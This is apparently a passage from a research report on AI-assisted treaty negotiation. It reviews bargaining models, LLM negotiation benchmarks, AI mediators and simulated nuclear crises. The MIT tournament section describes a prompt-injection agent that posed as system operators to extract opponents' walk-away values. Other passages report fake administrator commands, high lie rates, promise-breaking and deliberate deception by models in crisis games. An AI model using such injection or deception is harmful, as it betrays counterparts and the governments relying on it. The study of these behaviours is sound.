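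Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 October* (2023) records that a working group was still negotiating the financial terms in late 2023, and *Sea of investment* (2026) calls the rulebook for commercial mining incomplete. In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would seek permission to mine under United States law instead. Many members of the Authority's Council responded with "serious concerns and disappointment", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–28 March 2025* (2025). A better payment formula may not matter much to a company that can mine without the Authority's permission.

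### Acid rain and climate

A model called RAINS came closer to proposing the terms of a treaty. Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis developed it in the 1980s to study acid rain in Europe. The institute, near Vienna, had members from both sides of the Cold War. Sulphur from one country's power stations often falls on another country's forests and lakes. A 1985 agreement required each participating country to cut its sulphur emissions by 30%, although some countries could cut far more cheaply than others and some emissions did far more harm.

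RAINS estimated each country's emissions based on its energy use. It then used wind and weather data to calculate where the sulphur would fall, and compared the amount in each area with the critical load, the most that the local soil and water could absorb without lasting damage. Users could set a target, such as closing 60% of the gap between existing pollution and the critical loads, and have the program find the cheapest set of national cuts that met it.

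Negotiators used such a scenario as the starting point for the sulphur protocol signed in Oslo in 1994. The protocol gave countries different targets. By 2000, for example, Germany had to cut its emissions by 83% from their 1980 level and Britain by 50%. Governments bargained over the program's results, and some held out for smaller cuts or later dates. The cheapest plan for Europe can be expensive for a country whose emissions are cheap to cut or land on sensitive soil, and RAINS did not estimate how much each government would object to its share.

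The evidence that RAINS had influence is stronger than for the MIT model, because the treaty's form changed to match the kind of result RAINS produced. It is much harder to say how much RAINS reduced pollution. Sulphur emissions in Europe were also falling because heavy industry in the east had collapsed and power stations were switching from coal to gas.

C-ROADS, a climate model from the non-profit group Climate Interactive and researchers at MIT, has a narrower task. It adds up countries' emissions pledges and estimates the resulting warming in about a second on a laptop. American negotiators used it to examine proposals, and at the Copenhagen summit in 2009 its developers used it to show that the pledges would still leave the world on course for about 4°C of warming by 2100. This helped people understand how far the pledges fell short, but countries could accept the total and still disagree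 about who should make up the difference. There is no good evidence that C-ROADS led any government to promise more.

### Programs that propose a division

Adjusted Winner, a procedure that Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published in the 1990s, does take account of what the parties want. Two parties each divide 100 points among the issues, as the invented states X and Y did earlier. Each issue first goes to the party that gave it more points. The party that is ahead then hands over issues, starting with the one where the ratio of its points to the other party's is smallest, and splits an issue if necessary to make the totals equal. If both parties assign their points honestly, the result is efficient and neither would prefer the other's share.

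The procedure first gives X the compute cap and the inspection rules, worth 90 points to X, and gives Y chip exports, worth 60 to Y. X assigned three times as many points as Y to the cap but only 1.5 times as many to inspection, so X concedes on inspection. Y gets 60% of what it wants on that issue, which leaves each state with 72 points.

Unlike the sharing rules discussed earlier, Adjusted Winner ignores walk-away values. Suppose X would refuse anything below 80 and Y anything below 55. The procedure would still give each 72, which X would reject, although both would accept the original 90–60 split. It also assumes that the states can divide an issue smoothly, and it is hard to say what 60% of an inspection regime would be.

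In 1996, Brams and Jeffrey Togman applied the method to the 1978 Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel. They estimated how each side had valued six issues.

| Issue | Points for Israel | Points for Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Sinai | 35 | 55 |
| Diplomatic recognition of Israel | 10 | 5 |
| West Bank and Gaza | 20 | 10 |
| Linking the peace to the Palestinian question | 10 | 5 |
| Palestinian rights | 5 | 20 |
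| Jerusalem | 20 | 5 |

Egypt starts with Sinai and Palestinian rights, worth 75 points to it, and Israel starts with the other four issues, worth 60 points to it. If Egypt gives up one sixth of Sinai, each side has about 66 points. Egypt actually recovered all of Sinai but agreed to keep much of it free of troops, and Brams and Togman treated this concession on Israel's security as roughly equivalent to giving up one sixth of the territory.

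The match is less impressive than it looks, because the two researchers chose the points themselves, long after they knew what the parties had signed. Slightly different numbers would have given a different division, though moving five of Egypt's 20 points for Palestinian rights to Sinai would still have required Egypt to give up about a sixth of Sinai. Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat, who negotiated the accords, never confirmed either set of points. The exercise shows that the accords could have been fair by this measure, but not that the software would have helped the two leaders reach them. A collection edited by Sisk (1999) for the United States Institute of Peace includes a chapter by Brams on using Adjusted Winner in the South China Sea dispute, which remains unsettled.

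In the 1980s, Nyhart's group at MIT built ONDINE, a program closer to Forethought's mediator. Two parties negotiated through a computer and confidentially entered their walk-away values. If these left no room for a deal, the program reported this and prompted them for new information. If there was room, a later version calculated the efficient agreements while the parties bargained. They could view these agreements or learn only that their own draft could be improved, then continue negotiating on their own.

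That last choice is a good idea because the parties can keep looking for a better deal without either having to accept the machine's proposal. But Nyhart and Samarasan mistakenly describe efficient agreements as the ones with the highest combined satisfaction. The 60–80 package in the earlier example is efficient even though 90–60 has a higher total. A program built on their description would never have shown Y the trade it preferred. Nyhart and Samarasan also expected users to try to manipulate ONDINE, and said that their paper argued for experiments but reported no results from any.

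### When negotiators accept a model

In *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, Samarasan (1990) draws on two decades of attempts to use computers in disputes to set out three ideal conditions: all parties accept the use of a model, all understand it at some level, and all feel that the process belongs to them. The Law of the Sea delegates only partly met the third condition. They had not built the MIT model, but they could try out their own proposals and change assumptions they doubted. Nyhart and Samarasan thought it would work better still if the parties built a model together.

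If the sides don't use a model together, each can bring its own and attack the other's, which Samarasan calls "advocacy science". He says a common mistake is for technical experts to agree on a model separately and then hand the results to the politicians, who ignore any results they dislike. The experts have interests too, so the model can look more objective than it is. He found that no widely adopted method of settling disputes made explicit use of computers, partly because lawyers and mediators saw computers as unnecessary or as a threat to their role.

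Whether parties accept a model also seems to depend on what they ask it to do. Delegates could check the price of a pipe or the amount of sulphur in a lake without revealing how much they would concede. Adjusted Winner and ONDINE need that sensitive information to produce anything useful. The United States and China might therefore find it easier to share a model that estimated what a compute cap would cost, or how long a licence would delay a data centre, than one that required their walk-away values.

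## How well do current AI systems negotiate and mediate?

Researchers have tested language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in many thousands of practice negotiations, mostly over prices, rents and jobs. The best models now do about as well as business students in these exercises, and sometimes better. Researchers have tested AI mediators less often, and have published very few studies of AI in anything resembling diplomacy.

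### Bargaining with business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) compared models with people using cases from a negotiation course at an elite American business school. Two negotiators exchanged messages for six rounds, each with private instructions that gave the value of every possible term and of walking away. One case was a job offer with several issues, and the researchers measured the two sides' combined gain over walking away as a share of the maximum possible.

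In the earlier example of states X and Y, with walk-away values of 55, the 90–60 package gives the two states a combined gain of 40 points, the maximum. The 75–70 package gives them 35, which would score 35/40, or 0.875. The 23 pairs of students averaged almost the same, 0.874. When two copies of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, negotiated with each other, they averaged 0.960. But Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.754, both significantly worse than the students.

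Zhu and colleagues then added software that made each model keep track of what the other side seemed to want and plan its next move. Opus 4.5's score rose to 0.903, while GPT-5's hardly changed, and no model now did significantly worse than the students. This supports Forethought's view that people can speed up the development of these tools by building software around existing models, at least for models that aren't already near the maximum score.

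The measure suits companies better than states because it adds the two sides' gains together. That makes sense when both sides measure their gains in dollars, but nobody knows how to compare a gain for the United States with a gain for China.

The students also negotiated directly with GPT-5. When they haggled over the price of a property, GPT-5 took about 60% of the available gains. In a seven-issue job negotiation, held just after the students had been coached on how to trade across issues, the students took 54%, a lead that could be due to chance. GPT-5 was therefore a match for people who had just finished a course, but experienced diplomats would presumably be harder opponents.

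These results cover only 13 of the 326 models Zhu and colleagues started with. One screening test was a case with no zone of possible agreement, which a model passed only if it reliably walked away. That skill matters in treaty talks, where an assistant that pushes for agreement could persuade a government to accept a deal worse than none. Even among the 13, four models occasionally accepted such deals, the worst of them about 5% of the time. *The art of the automated negotiation*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes an agent that committed a buyer to paying $900 for an iPhone when he wanted to spend $500.

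Some of the models also lied often. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40% and GPT-5.2 about 34%, while Grok 4 got competitive results with a rate of 11%. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a lie rate of 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in those over price alone. Models that lied more than their opponents took slightly more of the gains. A government might therefore be tempted to let its delegate bluff, even though bluffing on both sides can keep them from finding a deal they would both accept.

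Arithmetic is an easier problem. GPT-5.2 calculated the value of its deals correctly every time, while the older GPT-4.1 did so only 5% of the time. An assistant could use an ordinary program for these calculations.

*PieArena* suggests that better models bargain better, but *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared people with four leading models, found no such improvement. People worked out what their opponents wanted and adapted to them. The models tended to stay at one extreme of the zone of possible agreement, whether their bargaining position was strong or weak. Four models are a small sample, and the two studies measured different things. A model could score well on a case where its position is strong and still fail to adjust when its position is weak.

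### A tournament between AI delegates

If both governments use AI delegates, the delegates will spend much of their time negotiating with other AIs. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied this kind of negotiation through a competition at MIT. In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for 451 AI agents, which conducted 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair's price, a rental contract and a job contract. The agents all ran on the same model, so they differed only in their instructions.

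Another model, GPT-4.5, rated the instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertive pursuit of one's own interests). Warm agents earned more points than cold ones overall because they reached deals more often. When Vaccaro and colleagues counted only the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they tended to have longer conversations, which were more likely to end in an impasse.

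One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it claimed little value, according to *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release from MIT's Sloan School of Management. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", did much better. Its instructions were to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal.

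Some of the agents that walked away from a rude opponent may have given up deals that were better than nothing. A company can find another supplier, but a government can't replace China or the United States with another country, so its delegate would need to judge an offer by its terms and ignore the tone. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with poor alternatives may stay at the table however the other side behaves.

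The link between warmth and success is also only a correlation. People wrote their own agents' instructions, and those who asked for empathy may have written better instructions in other ways. Warm agents asked more questions, which fits the evidence that human negotiators miss deals because they rarely ask about the other side. However, an earlier version of the analysis, covering about 120,000 negotiations, linked direct questions to dominance instead.

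Before bargaining, the overall winner, "NegoMate", followed instructions to work out its own goals, the importance of each issue, the price at which it would walk away and the other side's likely priorities. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition, but the exercises were much simpler than negotiating a treaty.

The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", relied on prompt injection, slipping commands into text that an AI system will read in the hope that it obeys them. It sent its opponents a message that looked like an instruction from the people running the system, asking them to list three offers, from their opening bid to their best and final one, and promising that the answers "will not be visible to me". Many complied, so Inject+Voss knew how far they would go and objected to any offer that fell short. The opposing agents rated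 it among the worst 4% to deal with. Its creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

A delegate in treaty talks would hold the kind of information that this trick extracts. Forethought's mediator could block suspicious messages between delegates, but it would have to read them, so it could be tricked too, and it knows every party's secrets. NegoMate's instructions included defences against leaks, but a rival intelligence service would have far more time and money to get around such defences than the contestants had.

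Another concern is that one side may have a more capable AI agent than the other. The Stanford HAI article reports that in retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. In treaty negotiations, the state with the better AI might get better terms, and the state with the weaker AI would have reason to distrust the whole procedure.

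### Six parties and a veto

Most of these tests involve two parties. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first difficult tests with more than two. Six agents negotiate over a project such as an airport. They include the company that proposes the project, a funder, and parties that would benefit from or oppose it. They must settle five issues with three to five options each, which gives 720 possible deals. A deal passes if at least five parties, including the company and the funder, find it acceptable. In the original game, only about 55 deals pass. Each agent knows only its own scores for the possible deals. After 24 turns, the company makes a final proposal.

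With the most successful set of instructions, GPT-4, then the best model available, found a deal that passed in 81% of games, but a deal acceptable to all six parties in only 33%. Without an instruction to work out what the other parties wanted, these figures fell to 60% and 15%. Diplomats face a similar gap between broad and unanimous support. A climate agreement may survive without one small emitter, but a cap on training compute could fail if a single state that can build frontier AI stays out.

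In every game played with the best instructions, the company's agent at some point proposed a deal that would have passed. In about a fifth of those games, it still finished with a deal that failed. A mediator might have prevented this by keeping a single negotiating text and recording each party's reaction to every draft.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also told one agent to sabotage the talks by isolating another party, and found that it could build a coalition against its target. A state that prefers no treaty could try the same tactic.

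GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models would probably do better, given how much models have improved at two-party bargaining. The agents struggled because they had to guess each other's preferences. An ordinary program that knew everyone's scores could have checked all 720 deals instantly. None of these experiments included a confidential mediator that could ask each party for its preferences.

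### Machines as mediators

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that might represent the whole group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule used those predictions to select one. The members then criticised the chosen statement, and the machine revised it.

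This resembles how a mediator uses a single negotiating text. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points during the process. The team found similar results when it repeated the exercise with a representative sample of the British population.

An advantage of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants with no professional experience. The task was also easier than negotiating a treaty. Participants lost nothing by endorsing a statement, so they had little reason to misrepresent their views. A group statement can also succeed by being vague, whereas a vague definition of a training run in a treaty would satisfy both sides only until one used the ambiguity to train a larger model. The machine also didn't check whether the opinions it combined were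 factually correct, while a mediator on AI limits would face claims about chips and computing power that are false or out of date.

*AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, compared a GPT model with novice human mediators in disputes, where the parties are often angry. The model intervened more often when the parties were more frustrated, and participants in the user studies rated its interventions as more effective and more likely to resolve the dispute than the novices'. But these ratings are only participants' opinions, and professional mediators would be a better comparison for a system meant to mediate between two governments.

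### Strategic Headwinds

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has built one of the few AI tools aimed at an actual peace negotiation. Its Futures Lab launched *Strategic Headwinds*, a series on ending the war in Ukraine, to help policymakers in Washington, Kyiv, Brussels and elsewhere prepare for talks. The series combines expert surveys with results from an AI model, and the lab also released an interactive program of the same name. Benjamin Jensen, the lab's director, said in a radio story carried by WBGO (2025) that the program draws on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's position to look for areas of agreement.

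CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, a report that builds on the series, describes the method in more detail. The team collected the full text of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 articles from major news outlets on possible talks over Ukraine, and loaded them into Donovan, Scale AI's data-analysis platform. When a researcher asked a question, the software retrieved relevant passages and a commercial language model used them to write an answer. This makes the model less likely to invent facts. The researchers asked first what past agreements had in common, then what mattered in Ukraine, then what could block a deal. Finally, they had the model draft three agreements.

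| Draft | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Minimalist | Ceasefire and withdrawal of Russian forces; nothing on security guarantees, territorial claims or NATO; no international monitoring |
| Moderate | Ceasefire, Russian withdrawal and a buffer zone; non-aggression pact; Ukraine neutral and without some of its pre-war land; international monitoring |
| Comprehensive | Russia recognises Ukraine's borders and withdraws from disputed territory; the two countries sign a mutual defence pact; accountability for war crimes |

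The drafts have the clauses one would expect in a peace agreement, but it is hard to imagine the parties signing the "minimalist" or the "comprehensive" one. The minimalist draft asks Russia to withdraw its forces and offers it almost nothing in return. The comprehensive draft would commit Ukraine to defend the country that invaded it. CSIS recognised that some of the comprehensive draft's terms might be bad for Ukraine and asked the model for an alternative. A model can use old treaties to check that a draft hasn't left out a usual clause, such as monitoring, but it doesn't learn from them what Moscow or Kyiv would accept. CSIS's method also had no step for estimating either side's walk-away value.

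The news articles couldn't fill that gap, because they mostly report what governments say in public. Agreement between the model and experts is also weak evidence that the model is right. In CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?*, the model and the experts both conclude that Ukraine must avoid legal recognition of Russia's control of occupied land. But CSIS scholars had chosen the articles the model read, so its conclusion partly reflected expert opinion.

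CSIS later used findings from the series to assess proposals for the real talks, including in *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?*. Strategic Headwinds therefore offers analysis to outside observers, and perhaps to some negotiators, but there is no public evidence that it changed what any delegation offered or accepted. The lab warns that language models need proper testing and current data to be reliable here, and that policymakers should combine them with expert judgement.

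It has also asked mediators what they want. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. The mediators struggled most with scattered information and the number of actors in a conflict. They worried about confidentiality and software misrepresenting the parties. The report recommends tests designed for mediation and a narrow pilot tool for simulating scenarios, with human mediators keeping control of the process. This proposal is much less ambitious than Forethought's mediator.

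### What researchers have not tested

In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) tried to count the studies that test AI for diplomacy and other foreign policy work. They screened 79,954 records of papers on AI and related subjects published since 2018 and found 12 such studies. Seven of these use stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy. The other five cover military decision support, wargames, escalation, bias about disputed territories, and ethical choices in international events. Judging by their titles, none tests whether an AI system can help governments find or draft a treaty. Pozniak and Sania excluded the MIT competition because it was about negotiation in general.

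The search relied mainly on titles and abstracts, so it could have missed some studies, and governments may have run secret tests. But even if the true number were much larger than 12, it would be tiny compared with the effort that goes into testing AI on mathematics or programming. Testing is scarce partly because states are reluctant to release records of real negotiations, which would make the best test material.

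Existing tests also end once the parties reach an agreement. They rarely assess whether it would last, even though a treaty that collapses after a year may leave its members worse off than if they had never signed. They seldom measure whether the negotiators came to trust each other.

Pozniak and Sania recommend testing AI separately on individual foreign ministry tasks, such as mapping the actors in a dispute and their constraints, generating policy options, flagging unclear clauses in a draft, and tracking whether states are keeping an agreement. A bargaining assistant would have to do most of these. They also want researchers to compare people working alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Testing the two together would show whether officials catch the AI's mistakes or simply start to rely on it.

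The first step, finding out what a state wants, will be especially hard to test. In the games, the researchers write each party's priorities into its instructions as points. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real users often find it difficult to state their priorities this way, and may refuse to trade some things, such as safety, for money. A state's officials also disagree about its priorities.

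Suppose state Y's original 20, 20 and 60 points for the compute cap, inspection rules and chip exports are its trade ministry's numbers, and the defence ministry would give 50, 30 and 20. By the defence ministry's numbers, the three efficient packages that the mediator found are worth 20, 35 and 50 to Y, all less than its walk-away value of 55. No other package would work either, because once X had the 55 points it also needs, Y could keep at most about 54. A game would give the assistant one set of numbers and score it on whether it found the deal, but in real talks, whether a deal exists depends on which ministry speaks for Y.

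The answer could also change during the talks. If Y learned to make advanced chips itself, it would care less about X's exports, and even the trade ministry's numbers might move towards the defence ministry's. Y would have good reason to keep this secret, since X would otherwise learn that its main source of leverage had weakened.

Researchers could test some of this by giving an assistant conflicting briefs from two ministries, with no point values in either, and changing one of them halfway through. Pozniak and Sania argue that a good test should reward a system for pointing out trade-offs and uncertainty instead of forcing a single answer. In this test, the best response would be to tell Y's government that its ministries disagree about whether any deal is worth signing.

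## How do language models behave in simulated diplomacy and nuclear crises?

A delegate can understand its own government perfectly and still give it bad advice if it misjudges the other side. In the earlier example, the compromise is worth 75 points to X and 70 to Y, and X's walk-away value is 55. Suppose Y might sign and then cheat, which would leave X with only 20 points. If the chance of cheating is *q*, the deal is worth 75 − 55*q* to X, so X should sign only if *q* is below about 36%. A delegate that estimates 30% will recommend the deal, and one that estimates 45% will recommend refusing it or asking for stricter terms.

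Most evidence on how language models expect states to behave comes from games in which the models play the states. In these games, the models often threaten, bluff and break promises, partly because of each game's rules and wording.

### Early experiments

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta published Cicero, a program that played the game about as well as people do. Cicero combined a fairly small language model with planning algorithms and needed extensive training on human games (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025). Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) found that it won mainly through better moves, and much less through good communication. Cicero's success is therefore weak evidence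 that AI can conduct diplomacy. Its planner also had a complete list of legal moves, which treaty negotiators don't have.

Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of invented nations in simulated conflicts. Most of the models escalated, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Some started arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. This unpredictability is worse in an assistant than a steady bias towards force, which officials could learn to correct for.

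### Nuclear crises between models

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a much more detailed experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for 21 games in total.

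On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 moves. The lowest eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The next was a return to the starting positions, followed by diplomatic and economic pressure, conventional war, nuclear threats, limited nuclear strikes and finally an all-out attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave each move a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

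| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached the level of limited nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached the level of a threat against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched its announcements | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Average error in predicting the opponent, in ladder points | 85 | 149 | 97 |

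At least one side reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. This may overstate how often anybody fired a weapon, because the count includes every move valued at 450 or more, and two of the moves above that line are threats. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that imitated accidents by randomly pushing some nuclear moves further up the ladder. It had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. (A few of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text attributes both cases to the accident rule.)

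Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

A delegate that never considered concessions would be useless, since every trade between X and Y requires each to give something up. But Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that had made the more extreme move gained territory, and a side won by getting far enough ahead. One side's gain was the other's loss, so there was no zone of possible agreement by the measure that decided the winner. The players also had no agreement to sign. The briefings encouraged escalation too. One warned that the state would lose its allies if it backed down, and another said that success required "decisive nuclear action".

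However, the rules don't fully explain the models' behaviour. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory. No model tried a symbolic concession, which is striking because such a concession is only five points below a return to the starting positions and would have given up very little.

Claude was the most effective deceiver. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear threats begin to turn into nuclear strikes, its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time. Its opponents could see its recent announcements and actions but failed to adjust.

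The models' predictions about their opponents matter more for a bargaining assistant than the moves they chose. GPT-5.2 tended to expect milder actions than its opponents took. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", but Claude's private reasoning shows that it was deliberate. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and seems to have assumed that its opponent did too. A delegate could make the same mistake about a foreign government whose aims differ from those of the delegate's own government.

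The worst predictions came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one, and it escalated much further in the games with a deadline. In one of these, Claude was close to winning with one turn left. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat and that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

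Claude had extrapolated from its opponent's past behavior even though circumstances had changed. A delegate could do the same with a state that had bluffed through years of talks but now feared that its rival was months from a decisive lead in AI. But the deadline may not have caused the change. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including one in which defeat meant the end of the regime, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. Newer versions have since replaced all three models he tested.

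### Would a model join an arms control agreement?

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI, covers arms control directly. Its 151 scenarios include 76 on escalation in a crisis and 25 each on arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from getting them. Eight American and Chinese models acted as advisers to a named state and picked one of a fixed set of options. The researchers asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

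In one arms control scenario, a nuclear power is under pressure to join a ban on nuclear tests. Officials in its weapons programme warn that a ban would slow technical progress. The model has to advise the state whether to join. Across all the arms control scenarios, GLM advised against cooperating 72% of the time and Gemini 69%, while ERNIE advised cooperating 59% of the time and GPT-5.2 56%.

These figures probably make the models look more hostile to agreements than they are. Jensen and colleagues repeated three of the arms control questions with "None of the above" as an added option, and asked any model that chose it to describe what it would do instead. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A bargaining assistant's job is to work out such conditions, but the main test gave the models no way to suggest any. The result was consistent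 but rests on only three questions.

Every arms control question also included a sentence giving the opinion of local officials. In the test ban scenario, the officials said that joining might give rivals an advantage. Since there was no version without the officials' opinion, nobody can tell how much it influenced the answers.

In the non-proliferation scenarios, the models chose how strongly a state should act against another state's nuclear programme. An AI treaty would raise a similar question about countries that refused to join and kept building larger models. Every model chose the middle option in most of its answers, though in one scenario that option was covert sabotage. DeepSeek chose the most forceful option 9% of the time and Claude almost never did. Claude chose no intervention 48% of the time, more than any other model. The paper's worked example labels a military strike "no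 intervention" and doing nothing "high intervention". This is probably a misprint, but if the same mistake affected the scoring, some of the answers at the two extremes would be reversed.

On whether to build nuclear weapons, the models hardly differed, and at least 99% of each model's answers were against it. They differed most in crises, where the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Even that rate adds up, because a leader who used nuclear weapons in 1.9% of decisions would do so at least once in about a quarter of crises lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. (This assumes that the decisions are independent.)

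A model's restraint in a crisis doesn't predict whether it will favour arms control in its advice. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios but advised against arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. A government that chose its AI delegate based on crisis tests could end up with one that advised against treaties unusually often.

The models also contradicted themselves. When asked the same arms control question five times, with the options in random order, they gave the same answer every time for 65% of questions, ranging from 48% for ERNIE to 86% for Gemini. An official who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the opposite advice if asked again.

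Changing the named state also had a large effect. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. In arms control, every model's answers varied significantly with the state. Some variation is necessary if the models are to help predict how particular states will act. In the "None of the above" test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But Jensen and colleagues had no answers from officials or experts to compare with the models' answers, so the benchmark can't show whether the variation reflects real differences between governments or stereotypes of them.

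The language of a question may also matter. All the benchmark's questions were in English, but the paper cites a study by Touchent (2026) in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Two delegates running on the same model might therefore disagree about the same state if one worked in English and the other in Chinese.

### Broken promises and cheap talk

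Duffy and colleagues built software that lets language models play Diplomacy without special training. To measure reliability, they had four models each play France in eight games. GPT-4o identified the promises France made in its messages and checked whether France's next moves kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises on average, and Kimi-K2 broke 51%.

If X's delegate expected Y to cheat as often as Gemini broke promises, it would just recommend the 75–70 deal, worth 55.6 points to X. If it expected Y to cheat as often as Kimi-K2 did, the deal would be worth only 46.8 points, and the delegate would advise X to refuse. Neither model's behavior shows how often Washington or Beijing would break a treaty.

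When Duffy and colleagues had language models play Diplomacy, the models broke promises to stay out of each other's way 10–30% of the time, and promises to join an attack or support another player's units 60–78% of the time. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models kept the promises that required the least sacrifice. But a support order is one of the harder moves in Diplomacy, and the same paper found that models rarely use it and often get it wrong. Because the study counted a failure to act as a broken promise, some apparent betrayals may have been mistakes, and the rates may not measure dishonesty.

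The models' aggression also depended on their instructions. With the basic instructions, Mistral-Small kept its units in place in 59% of its orders. When Duffy and colleagues told it that holding still never wins and that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards", the share fell to 24%. Another model, Devstral-Small, won nine games out of ten with the aggressive instructions and three out of ten without them. By changing the instructions, a government could get either a cautious or a warlike simulation of its rival from the same model.

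Messages from the other side can also distort a delegate's view of it. In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile neighbours, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies changed their attitudes more often than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. Fake administrator commands changed them even more. Other models may be harder to fool, but a delegate should not update its estimate of the other side's intentions just because the messages are persuasive.

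Messages can also help. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested its effect on four small open models in 19,200 ten-round games. One type of game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. In half the games, each model sent its partner one sentence before every round.

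The models changed their choice from one round to the next 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them. With messages, they also cooperated 26 to 30 percentage points more often, depending on the game, and earned more. When the instructions presented the game as international relations, messages made play significantly steadier in 13 of 16 combinations of model and game. The only cases where messages made play less steady were in games presented as social or team interactions.

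Much of this improvement came from correcting a defect in two of the models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, they switched choices in more than 90% of rounds, even in a game where one choice was always better. Governments don't alternate between keeping and breaking a treaty in this way, and larger models may not either. Part of the effect may also have been unrelated to what the messages said. When Lorè and colleagues replayed Qwen's decisions, unrelated filler text made its choices steadier too, by a bit more than half as much as a real message did. The study didn't measure whether the models told the truth.

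The contrast with Payne's games fits the theory of cheap talk, which holds that such messages can carry information when the parties' interests overlap enough. Payne's players were fighting over territory and had reason to mislead each other, while most of the games in this study rewarded coordination. In talks on AI, delegates might therefore learn more from each other's messages about how to handle accidents, which both states want to avoid, than from messages about how close either state is to a breakthrough.

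### Predicting people

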